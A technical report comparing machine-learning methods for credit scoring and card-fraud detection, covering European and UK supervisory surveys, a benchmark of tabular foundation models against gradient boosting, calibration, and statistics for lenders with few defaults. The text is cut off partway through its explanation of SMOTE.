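# Machine-learning credit scoring and card-fraud detection in retail banking: accuracy with limited data, fairness and the cost of errors

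## How banks score loan applicants and screen card payments

Credit scoring means using data about a person to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Card-fraud detection means estimating how likely it is that someone other than the cardholder is making a payment. Retail banks, which serve households, do both by fitting a model to past loans or payments whose outcomes they know, then using the model to estimate a probability for each new case.

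Credit scoring and card-fraud detection use nearly the same mathematics but work on different timescales. A lender decides on a given customer a few times in a lifetime and waits a year or more to learn whether each decision was right. A card issuer may make several decisions about a customer in a day, each in a fraction of a second, and usually learns of its mistakes within weeks or months.

### One loan application

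When a customer asks to borrow €8,000 over four years, the bank builds a single row of data about her. Some of it comes from the application form (income, job, whether she rents or owns her home), some from the bank's own records if she already has an account there, and some from a credit bureau, a company that gathers repayment records from many lenders. A traditional scorecard uses only ten to twenty of these variables, and where bureaus are well developed, their data tend to provide most of its predictive power.

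The model uses the row to estimate the applicant's probability of default (PD), the chance that she will fail to repay as agreed within a set period, here twelve months. Lenders usually count a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. The bank refuses applicants whose PD is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10% and her PD is 6%, she gets the loan, perhaps without anyone looking at the file. A loan officer may review applicants close to the cut-off.

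A year later, the bank checks whether the borrower was ever 90 days overdue. If she wasn't, it adds her record to the training data with the label "good". This convention is fairly crude, because the same label applies to a borrower who misses two payments and catches up and to one who pays on time for a year and stops in month fifteen.

Had her PD been 14%, the bank would have refused her, and a year later there would be no account to look at.

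### One card payment

The same customer now buys headphones online for €240 with her card. The shop's bank sends a request for approval, called an authorisation request, through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued her card, which has to answer while she waits. To compare the payment with her past behaviour, the issuing bank's model uses her usual amounts, the time since her last purchase, the shop's country and the number of payments in the past hour. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, likewise says that banks look for anomalies in patterns of amounts, frequencies and counterparties to detect fraud, operational errors and other risks (EBA, 2025).

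The bank approves a payment if its fraud score is low and blocks it if the score is very high. For scores in between, the bank can ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase in its app, or it can approve the payment and raise an alert for an investigator.

If the bank approves a payment made by a thief, the cardholder may notice it on her statement and dispute it. The bank can then reverse the payment through the card network and recover the money from the shop or its bank. This reversal, called a chargeback, also labels the payment as fraud in the data used to train the next model. These labels arrive late and are sometimes wrong, because some cardholders never notice a small theft, which is then labelled legitimate, and others dispute purchases they made themselves.

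When a bank blocks a legitimate payment, it can discover the mistake by asking the customer, who will often complain before the bank contacts her. But asking a refused loan applicant can't establish whether she would have repaid.

### From a row of data to a probability

The oldest of the common models is logistic regression, the method behind the traditional scorecard. It gives each variable a weight, adds the weights up to a total z, and converts z into a probability:

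PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, z starts at −3.0, a missed payment in the past year adds 1.2, and card balances close to the limit add 0.7. An applicant with neither has z = −3.0 and a PD of 4.7%, while one with both has z = −1.1 and a PD of 25%. A scorecard is this same model with the weights rescaled into points, often so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment. On that scale, having both lowers the score by about 55 points. Anyone at the bank can see which factors lowered an applicant's score. The drawback is that a missed payment adds the same 1.2 for a student as for a pensioner unless an analyst writes in an exception.

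Gradient boosting finds such exceptions automatically. It starts with the average default rate as its guess for everybody, then builds a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the person has held an account for less than a year and, if so, the second might be whether their card balances are above 80% of the limit. The tree sorts past borrowers into groups for which the current guess is too low or too high, and shifts z a little for each group. The next tree does the same with the remaining errors, and there are often hundreds of trees. To score a new applicant, the model adds up the shifts from every tree and puts the total through the formula above. Because the second question applies only to new customers, the model can learn that high balances matter a lot for them and very little for long-standing customers. However, the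 bank loses the readable list of points, and if the training data contain few defaults, the later trees start to fit chance patterns.

A neural network passes the row through layers of simple units. In the most common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with the results, and a final unit applies the logistic formula. Without the middle layers, the network would be a logistic regression. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error on past cases. There may be thousands or millions of weights, so training usually requires many examples. However, the network can use raw data, such as a customer's last 200 payments in order, without an analyst deciding beforehand what to count. Two newer families of models are based on neural networks. Developers pretrain tabular foundation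 models on many mostly synthetic tables so that the models can predict on a new table without further training. Banks pretrain transaction foundation models on customers' payment and account histories and reuse them for several tasks.

### What counts as a good model

In this example, which uses invented figures, a bank granted 1,000 loans without using its new model, waited a year, and then computed the probability of default (PD) that the model would have given each borrower when the loan was granted.

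| Average PD in the group | Loans | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 | 291 |
| 10% | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

If the bank had refused the two riskiest groups, it would have turned away 200 people, 36 of whom went on to default. The other 164 are false positives, meaning good applicants whom the model marks as bad. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, here 36 out of 200, or 18%. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the model flags, here 36 out of 50, or 72%. With a looser cut-off that refuses only the riskiest 40 people, precision rises to 40% and recall falls to 32%. The same model produces both sets of results, so a precision or recall figure means little unless the cut-off is also known.

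AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The borrowers in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and the model ranks about 82% of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.82.

Calibration, which is separate from ranking, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. In the 10% group, 20 of 160 borrowers (12.5%) defaulted, so the model somewhat understates the risk there. Its predictions for the other groups match the observed rates exactly. Doubling every PD in the table would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the bank would then expect about twice as many defaults as occur. Calibration therefore matters a great deal to a lender that sets interest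 rates or reserves from the PD.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is nearly useless here because a bank that refuses nobody is right in 95% of cases without catching any defaulters. Refusing the two riskiest groups lowers accuracy to 82%.

The problem is worse for card fraud because frauds are much rarer than loan defaults. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 80% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it catches 800 of the 1,000 frauds but also flags 9,990 honest purchases, or about 12 for every fraud caught. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is therefore about 7%. Precision is this low, even though the detector's other figures look excellent, because of class imbalance, the rarity of defaults or frauds compared with good cases.

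### Four shortages of data

Banks hold a lot of data, but useful data can still run short in four ways that call for different remedies.

A new lender, or an old one with a new product, might have only a few hundred past loans, which is enough for a simple scorecard but little data for a model that combines hundreds of decision trees.

Even a bank with many customers may have few defaults or few confirmed frauds. A portfolio of 100,000 mortgages with a default rate of 0.3% contains 300 defaults, and those 300 provide most of the information a model can use to recognise risky borrowers. Having few defaults also makes the model's performance harder to measure. The recall of 72% above is based on 50 defaulters, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60% and 84%. With 5,000 defaulters, the margin would be little more than one point on either side.

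A thin file is a credit record too short or sparse to support a reliable score. The applicant may be young, a recent immigrant, or someone who has always paid in cash. Even a bank with ten million other customers has almost no information about that applicant.

Banks also lack outcomes for the applicants they refuse. If the bank in the table had refused the two riskiest groups, it would have observed 14 defaults among 800 borrowers. Its records would not show that, of the 200 applicants it refused, 36 would have defaulted and 164 would have repaid. A model trained on those records learns only about people whom an earlier model approved. Doubling lending under the same cut-off would not fix this, because it would only give the bank twice as much data about the same sort of borrower.

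### What large European banks use

The best official data on what banks do in practice come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects yearly returns from them on their use of new technology. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, an ECB newsletter of 20 November, report that banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring and fraud detection, increased strongly between 2023 and 2024. The returns came from 107 banks in 2023 and 110 in 2024.

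Figures in the newsletter's annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), imply that roughly 15 supervised banks had AI credit scoring in production and 38 had AI fraud detection. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of all supervised banks that reported such a system. Ten of the 13 used it for fraud detection, about 26% of the banks that reported one. If the base is the 110 banks of 2024, about 14% had AI credit scoring and 35% had AI fraud detection.

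These figures are low compared with the one usually quoted. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, says that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. Other estimates for credit scoring and fraud detection specifically are also higher. The EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence lists credit scoring among the areas where most EU banks already use AI. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 58% of industry respondents report using AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, but the survey covers fintech companies as well as established firms and appears to count pilots.

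Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The traditional scorecard is usually a logistic regression, so a bank could be reclassified as using AI without changing its software.

The 13 banks in the workshops mainly used models built from decision trees for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. The ECB mentions gradient boosting as an example of the well-established techniques in fraud detection, and concludes that AI is not yet a revolution in that field. None of the banks used generative AI for either task. For credit scoring, their reasons were development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. Most had built their models in house, though often on an outside company's cloud, and many ran the new credit models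 alongside the old ones, at least for an initial period. No bank let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. This keeps the model stable enough to audit, but a fraud detector then adapts to a new kind of fraud only when the bank retrains it.

All the banks that used AI for fraud detection kept people involved. Models raise alerts in real time and investigators follow them up, although at some banks human oversight happens only afterwards, for instance when a client complains. In lending, a person generally makes the decision, using the model's output as advice, and larger or more complex loans get more human attention. Small retail loans, the kind most households apply for, can be granted automatically. The ECB says in one place that this happens "sometimes" and in another that it happens "often". It also found that banks mean different things by a "human in the loop". In some cases,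 the phrase means only that an employee will explain the decision if the customer asks.

Most banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, especially systems they had built themselves. Some could name the risk factors behind an output but not trace how the system reached it, and the banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice. Machado is stricter, arguing that a bank does not really control a model unless it can explain the model's behaviour in terms that are useful for decisions. He also warns that historical retail credit data may carry structural biases, which he treats as a problem for the bank's soundness as well as for fairness, because a biased model can misprice risk.

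The banks reported higher accuracy, smaller fraud losses and fewer false positives, but none of this is evidence that the models work well. The ECB presents the annex as anonymised self-reporting, not a supervisory assessment, and neither the annex nor the newsletter gives an AUC, precision or recall for any bank. Singh and colleagues add that banks still struggle to put a financial figure on the benefits, a problem ECB inspectors had already found repeatedly. The sampled banks all used AI for these tasks already, each meeting lasted three to four hours, and the newsletter warns against generalising from 13 banks to the sector. The totals also count banks rather than decisions, so a lender that tries gradient boosting on one product in one country adds as much as a lender that scores everybody with it. The ECB's figures exclude small banks, where data are likely to be scarcest.

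A newer but less specific British survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth with the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded, including insurers and investment firms, used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope changed between rounds. The percentages also cover AI of every kind, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported, so the rise reveals little about credit models. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, no more than 9% used AI agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

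British financial firms use AI unevenly. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that almost half of them had ten systems or fewer, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, whereas the ECB's 13 banks seem to have relied more on in-house development. A lender with too little data to build a model can buy one, but only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they bought, against 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

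## Benchmarks of credit-scoring models on large and small samples

The banks in the ECB's workshops reported higher accuracy but gave no AUC that outsiders could check. Most published figures come from academic benchmarks, in which researchers run many models on the same past loans and compare the predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. Bart Baesens and co-authors published an early benchmark in 2003, Lessmann and colleagues updated it in 2015, and Gunnarsson and colleagues tested deep neural networks, which have many layers, in 2021. Over that period, gradient boosting and other ensembles, which combine many simpler models, became the most accurate models. Deep networks added little on ordinary loan tables, and Gunnarsson and colleagues saw more promise for them in other kinds of data, such as text. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues,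 2026) compared 33 classifiers on 14 sets of loans, and tabular foundation models took the top four places. Baesens worked on all four studies, so the 2026 result doesn't come from newcomers promoting their own method.

### How a tabular foundation model works

An ordinary credit model learns only from the bank's own loans, whereas a tabular foundation model does most of its learning beforehand, on tables that are usually unrelated to banking.

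The developer first writes a program that generates artificial tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), from the Paris company Neuralk-AI, describes a version in which each table starts as a random diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable's value is a random function of the variables that point to it, and that function may be a straight line, a smooth curve or a series of steps. Some variables become the table's columns, and another, divided into classes, becomes the outcome to predict. The program also deletes cells from half the tables, because real tables have gaps. An artificial table might resemble a loan book by chance, with one variable influencing two others that together influence the outcome, but its columns have no names and nobody has put any knowledge of credit into it.

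For each invented table, the network receives some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of the rest. The penalty for each prediction is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the true outcome. A probability of 90% costs 0.11 and a probability of 10% costs 2.3. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to other tables. After millions of them, the network's predictions approximate a quantity that would be hopeless to calculate directly:

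p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D stands for the labelled rows, x for a new applicant's data, y for her outcome, and φ for one mechanism that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all the mechanisms the program could have drawn, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. With only a few hundred rows, many mechanisms fit, and the average depends more on which ones the program tends to draw. A boosted model has much less prior information to rely on and is more likely to fit chance patterns.

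The bank's part is short. It supplies its past loans, with their outcomes, as context, adds the rows of new applicants, and runs the network. No weights change. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report by the company Prior Labs on the model that won the credit benchmark, describes three stages. The network first reads down each column, so that it can place an income of €40,000 relative to the other incomes in this particular table. It then condenses each row into a single list of numbers. Finally, it compares the applicant's list with those of past borrowers and takes a weighted average of their outcomes:

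PD = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if that borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid, and the weights α add up to 1. Borrowers whose lists match the applicant's more closely get larger weights. If past defaulters account for 6% of the total weight, the PD is 6%. The model computes several of these averages in parallel, repeats the calculation with the columns reordered or rescaled, and combines the results.

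The network compares each applicant only with past borrowers, so her PD doesn't depend on who else applied that day. The bank can update the model by swapping old loans for newer ones, but it has to keep those loans, or a processed copy, available whenever the model runs. Comparing rows also takes a lot of computation, which long limited these models to small datasets. The first TabPFN, from 2023, handled about 1,000 rows, whereas TabPFN-3 handles a million if there are no more than 200 columns.

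### Fourteen sets of loans

The datasets in the credit benchmark range from 1,000 to 532,428 loans, with default rates between 6.7% and 40%. Two of them are proprietary. Baesens and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation: they split each dataset into five parts, trained every model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In each fold, they made 20 attempts to find good settings for each conventional model that had settings to tune. They ran the foundation models with default settings.

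The table gives the averages for some of the 33 models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

| Model | Type | Mean AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 0.764 | 0.125 |
| TabICLv2 | Tabular foundation model | 0.760 | 0.127 |
| CatBoost | Gradient boosting | 0.750 | 0.133 |
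| T2G-Former | Deep network | 0.749 | 0.131 |
| XGBoost | Gradient boosting | 0.725 | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 0.715 | 0.144 |
| TabPFN (2023) | Tabular foundation model | 0.703 | 0.143 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, TabPFN-3 correctly ranks about 15 more pairs than CatBoost, and CatBoost correctly ranks about 35 more than logistic regression. A bank that still uses a traditional scorecard would therefore get most of the available improvement by switching to ordinary gradient boosting.

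The lead is small but fairly consistent. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, and foundation models had the best AUC in 57 of the 70 folds, or 81.4%. TabPFN-3 won 25 folds, TabICLv2 won 21 and CatBoost won four. The 81.4% is weaker evidence than it appears, because nine of the 33 entrants were foundation models, narrow wins count as much as wide ones, and five folds of one dataset are far from independent tests. Baesens and colleagues ran a Bayesian comparison that treats AUC differences below 0.01 as negligible. It gives a probability of 0.57 that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and 0.43 that the two are equivalent.

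Some of the lead may also come from how the researchers prepared the data. For datasets with more than 99 usable columns, they used principal component analysis to replace the original variables with at most 99 weighted combinations of them. One dataset went from 2,986 variables to 99. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so blending the columns may hurt it more than it hurts a neural network. Twenty tuning attempts is also not many, and XGBoost may have done poorly compared with CatBoost because it wasn't tuned enough.

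Evidence from outside credit gives that doubt some support. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables from many fields, and found that foundation models did much worse than conventional models on tables with more than 100,000 rows. The conventional models got 25 tuning attempts and could then combine the tuned versions. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so they had no obvious reason to favour conventional models. In the credit benchmark, by contrast, TabPFN-3 lost to CatBoost on only one dataset, Home Credit, which has 307,511 loans. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a summary of Neuralk-AI's own TabBench results on 189 tables, reports that boosted trees overtake foundation models at about 44,000 rows when the outcome has two classes. It also reports that trees do better on smallish tables with many categorical columns, which would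 describe many loan application forms. But that comparison used accuracy, which is a poor measure when defaults are rare. All of this evidence gives a lender with several hundred thousand loans only a weak case for switching to a foundation model.

Tabular foundation models did not always perform well. The original TabPFN had a lower average AUC than logistic regression, and TabICLv2, which had the second-best average, ranked 29th out of 33 on one dataset.

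Baesens and colleagues also tested 27 methods for predicting loss given default, the share of a debt that the lender fails to recover after a default. Across seven datasets, TabPFN-3 had an average R² (the share of the variation in losses that a model explains) of 0.537, compared with 0.487 for CatBoost and 0.343 for linear regression. With only 130 cases, R² was 0.449 for TabPFN-3, 0.325 for CatBoost and 0.169 for linear regression. However, seven datasets is a small sample, and by far the largest relative gain came from a dataset with 594 cases.

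### Fewer loans and fewer defaults

To test the effect of limited data, Baesens and colleagues reduced the nine datasets with at least 30,000 loans in small steps to 100 loans each. In a separate experiment on six of these datasets, all with default rates above 15%, they removed defaulters to lower the default rate from 15% to 0.25%. At each step, they ran every model on the same loans with default settings.

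| Mean AUC | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 30,000 loans | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 | — |
| 15% default rate | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% default rate | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was 0.023 at 750 loans and 0.009 at 30,000. Below a few hundred loans, the results were noisy. A pretrained model helps a small lender more than a large one, but it is only a modest substitute for more data, because CatBoost with 30,000 loans did far better than TabPFN-3 with 750.

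These small samples came from large portfolios, and a bank with only 750 loans may differ from a big lender in other ways, such as its products or the quality of its records. Five of the 14 datasets are themselves small, with 1,000 to 9,578 loans, and provide a partial check. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on all five. Its AUC was 4.4% higher on a dataset of 1,225 loans and 4.5% higher on one of 5,960, compared with 0.2% on one of 80,000. However, the gain was not always smaller on larger datasets, and the largest, 5.9%, came on a proprietary dataset of 100,000 loans.

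The samples also contained many defaults for their size. At these datasets' default rates, 750 loans include between about 50 and 280 defaults, whereas 750 loans from a mortgage lender with a default rate of 0.3% would include about two.

The second experiment is closer to that lender's problem. As defaults became rarer, TabPFN-3's AUC lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.01 to 0.035, and CatBoost fell slightly behind logistic regression. AUC doesn't depend directly on the default rate, so apart from noise, the decline in every column comes from having fewer examples to learn from.

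Even at a default rate of 0.25%, the smallest of the six datasets would have about 59 defaults and the largest about 1,000. Neither experiment tested a small portfolio with a very low default rate, the combination a new mortgage lender usually faces. CatBoost was also untuned, and a bank with so few defaults would normally try remedies such as oversampling, which the next section covers.

Removing defaulters at random also doesn't fully reproduce a portfolio where defaults are naturally rare, as Baesens and colleagues acknowledge. The defaulters who remain are still typical of a risky portfolio. In a safe one, the lender has probably refused most applicants with obvious warning signs, so the few who default may look much like borrowers who repay. If so, they would be harder for any model to identify, and this experiment doesn't show whether TabPFN-3 would keep its lead.

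### Default rates that come out too low

TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but underpredicted the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average (about 20.7% against an actual 22.1%). TabICLv2 underpredicted in 13 of the 14 datasets and overpredicted by 4.38 points in the other, which left its predictions 0.68 points too low on average. CatBoost erred in both directions and overpredicted by 1.27 points on average. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points.

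Logistic regression does well here because its standard fitting procedure sets the constant term so that the predicted probabilities for the training loans add up to exactly the number of defaults among them. A tabular foundation model isn't fitted to the bank's loans, so its average prediction need not match their default rate. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's probabilities depend closely on the invented tables it trained on, and if those differ systematically from loan books, the PDs can be wrong even when the ranking is good. Baesens and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one possible cause, along with the choice of context rows and the way the model combines its passes, but they didn't test which is responsible.

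A bank can correct the probabilities afterwards, using loans with known outcomes that it kept out of the context. In Platt scaling, it takes the z that corresponds to each predicted PD and fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

In Platt scaling, a shifts all the predictions up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, for example, a PD of 6% becomes 6.6%. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from predicted to observed rates. It assumes no formula but generally needs more data. Platt scaling keeps applicants in the same order as long as b is positive, and isotonic regression can tie applicants but not reverse their order, so neither method changes the AUC much. TabPFN-3 also has an optional correction called temperature scaling, which adjusts the spread but has no separate shift.

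Many banks already calibrate their models in a separate step, so the bias needn't rule out TabPFN-3 even for setting reserves, where the level of the PD matters most. But recalibration also requires data on defaults. If 50 out of 1,000 loans default, the observed rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is as large as TabPFN-3's average bias in the benchmark. Baesens and colleagues do not establish whether the usual corrections work with so few defaults, or when the economy changes. The lenders that would gain most from a pretrained model may therefore be the least able to correct its probabilities.

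### Tables with fewer than 500 rows

Two studies of very small tables, neither specific to credit, seem to disagree about whether pretraining helps. *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (Knauer and Rodner, 2024) recommends starting with logistic regression. The study used 44 tables with 32 to 500 rows (median 204) and an L2-regularised version of logistic regression, which penalises large weights so that chance patterns have less influence. It compared this with two systems that choose and combine models automatically and with two pretrained networks, one of which was the original TabPFN.

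Logistic regression's AUC was within 3% of the best rival's on 55% of the tables, and equal or better on 16%. The comparison was hard on logistic regression because the best of four rivals' scores on a tiny table is partly luck. The number of rows was almost no help in predicting which method would win.

Van Leeuwen and van Erp (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, found instead that pretrained networks outperformed both traditional regression and tree-based methods on samples of fewer than 500 rows. In experiments with artificial data, the networks were competitive even against statistical models that had the right formula and good advance information about its weights.

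The studies disagree partly about what counts as a tie, so a small but consistent advantage can be reported as either a tie or a win. Knauer and Rodner treat a 3% difference as similar performance, and by that standard TabPFN-3 and CatBoost also tied in the credit benchmark. TabPFN still ranked above logistic regression in their significance test, although they warn that its developers had used 45% of the same tables when designing its synthetic training data.

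The choice of tables may also matter. Knauer and Rodner used small tables, whereas van Leeuwen and van Erp drew samples from TabArena, a collection of larger ones. The relationships in the data could also differ. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the original model's successors and their uses, suggests that the invented tables contain too few cases in which many variables each add a little to the outcome. It warns that errors from such a mismatch can persist even as the sample grows. A points-based scorecard assumes this kind of relationship, so logistic regression should perform well wherever the assumption is roughly true.

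The age of the networks probably explains more than any of this. Knauer and Rodner tested the first TabPFN, which also did worse than logistic regression in the credit benchmark, while the 2026 versions did much better. In BeyondArena, newer networks led on tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows, and most of these tables were not subsets of larger ones. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports an even harder test by the model's developers, who used only 16 labelled rows from each of 220 tables. The model beat every traditional method, although it had never trained on a table with fewer than 300 rows.

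Knauer and Rodner's advice to try logistic regression first is still sensible, because it takes almost no effort and gives the bank a model it can interpret. But logistic regression no longer seems likely to rank borrowers best. The credit benchmark is also becoming dated. By November 2026, Neuralk-AI was comparing its models with TabPFN-3.5, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, none of which Baesens and colleagues had tested.

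### Overlap with pretraining data

A network trained on public loan datasets could have memorized some of the answers, so Baesens and colleagues checked for this. TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 trained only on synthetic tables, which rules out direct copying. Two other models had trained on real tables, including all or part of three of the 14 loan datasets. Neither model seems to have benefited. Real-TabPFN, for instance, had an AUC of 0.6277 on the vehicle loans in its training data, while the version without that extra training had 0.6279.

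Indirect exposure is harder to rule out. Developers try many designs and keep those that score well on public tables, as the 45% overlap in Knauer and Rodner's study illustrates, so a model can suit familiar datasets without having trained on them. The best evidence against this explanation is that TabPFN-3 made its largest gain over CatBoost on a proprietary dataset.

### Predicting later loans from earlier ones

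A lender trains its model on old loans and uses it on new applicants, perhaps after interest rates have risen or the bank has started selling through a new website. Cross-validation as Baesens and colleagues used it ignores this order, so a model can learn from loans made after the ones it is tested on. They list tests on later periods and on other institutions as future work. All their AUCs may therefore be somewhat too high, and the ranking of the models could also change. Their datasets also mostly lack outcomes for refused applicants, which reject inference tries to estimate.

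*On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that TabPFNv2 was less stable on data that changed gradually over time and had many informative columns, and that older methods remained better there. Newer results in *Beyond IID* are more encouraging. For its time-ordered tables, the researchers trained models on rows from before a given date and tested them on later rows. Foundation models were competitive up to 100,000 rows, and time order had no significant effect on the best foundation model's rank after the researchers accounted for size. The models did have trouble when the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new country or hospital, which is much the same problem a lender would face when entering a new market.

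These tests have sometimes left out credit data for technical reasons. *TabDivER* (2026), a study of how to choose context rows, used TabReD, a collection of time-ordered industrial tables, but excluded its Home Credit default data because they have more than 500 columns, too many for the older networks in the study. TabPFN-3 can take 2,000 columns with up to 100,000 rows, which largely removes this obstacle.

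Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, did include credit data, but tested a different kind of change. They gave foundation models 2,220 records of home-equity credit lines as context, then tested them on 6,914 records from a second group with a substantially different share of good and bad borrowers. The models had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.74 on borrowers like those in the context, and all of them did worse on the second group. A recession also changes the share of borrowers who default, but it can change which borrowers default too, which this test didn't cover. The test also left out gradient boosting and logistic regression, so it doesn't show whether a bank would have been better off with either.

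## Remedies for few defaults, short credit histories and missing outcomes

A lender deciding whether to replace its scorecard with TabPFN-3 has to compare the two on its own borrowers, and with few defaults the comparison may be too noisy to settle anything. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published an approximate formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC, which measures how far the AUC from one sample typically falls from the true value:

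SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (g − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × g)

Here A is the AUC, d is the number of defaulters and g is the number of good borrowers. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random defaulters both rank as riskier than one random good borrower. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random defaulter ranks as riskier than both of two random good borrowers.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 on 1,000 loans, of which 20 defaulted. Then Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.064, so the true AUC could plausibly lie between 0.63 and 0.87. With 200 defaults among 10,000 loans, the standard error falls to 0.020 and the range narrows to 0.71–0.79. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the extra defaults, since the standard error would still be 0.063 with 10,000 loans and 20 defaults.

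Comparing two models on the same loans is somewhat easier, because a defaulter who looks safe tends to lower both AUCs. If the errors of the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, a generous assumption, the standard error of the difference is about 0.028 with 20 defaults and 0.009 with 200. TabPFN-3's average lead over CatBoost in the credit benchmark was 0.014. A lender with 20 defaults would have little chance of detecting a lead that small, and one with 200 would usually miss it too. With 20 defaults, even the lead of 0.049 over logistic regression would be within the margin of error.

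The formula works fairly well when there are enough cases. In a simulation in *Resolving power* (2023), with events in 1% of cases and an AUC of 0.65, the 95% interval ran from 0.596 to 0.702, and the formula gave 0.591 to 0.709. But *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the formula can understate the variance, which makes its intervals too narrow. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), Tasche simulated credit scores with a true AUC of 0.716 for 250 good borrowers and 5 to 50 defaulters. With 15 or fewer defaulters, the intervals he tested missed the true AUC too often. With 20 or fewer, they often included 0.5, so a lender could not have ruled out that a useful score was no better than chance.

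With no defaults at all, a lender can't compute an AUC, but it can still put an upper bound on the PD. If borrowers default independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no defaults among n loans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 loans, the bound is 0.6%. A spotless record on 500 loans is therefore compatible with a default rate of one in 170.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, extended this calculation to a portfolio with several rating grades. They assume that the grades are ranked correctly, so the best grade can't be riskier than the others, and its bound can use data on every borrower. The worst grade's bound can use only its own borrowers. In their example, 800 borrowers in three grades have no defaults, and the 95% bounds, from best grade to worst, are 0.37%, 0.43% and 0.99%.

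The assumption that defaults are independent is weak, because a recession can push many borrowers into default at once. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for correlated defaults, using a correlation value from the international rules for corporate loans, the worst grade's bound rose from 0.99% to 2.78%. The bound also depends on the confidence level, which is chosen by convention. Without correlation, it is 0.23% at 50% confidence and 2.28% at 99.9%.

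### SMOTE and class weighting

When defaults are rare, many analysts rebalance the training data so that defaults count for more. They can copy defaulters' records (random oversampling), discard good borrowers' records (random undersampling), or create synthetic records of defaulters, usually with the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE, 2002). Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, found more than 34,000 works that cite the original SMOTE paper.

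SMOTE starts from one real defaulter, finds the five other defaulters whose data are most similar, and picks one of the five at random. It then places an artificial defaulter at a random point on the straight line between the two:

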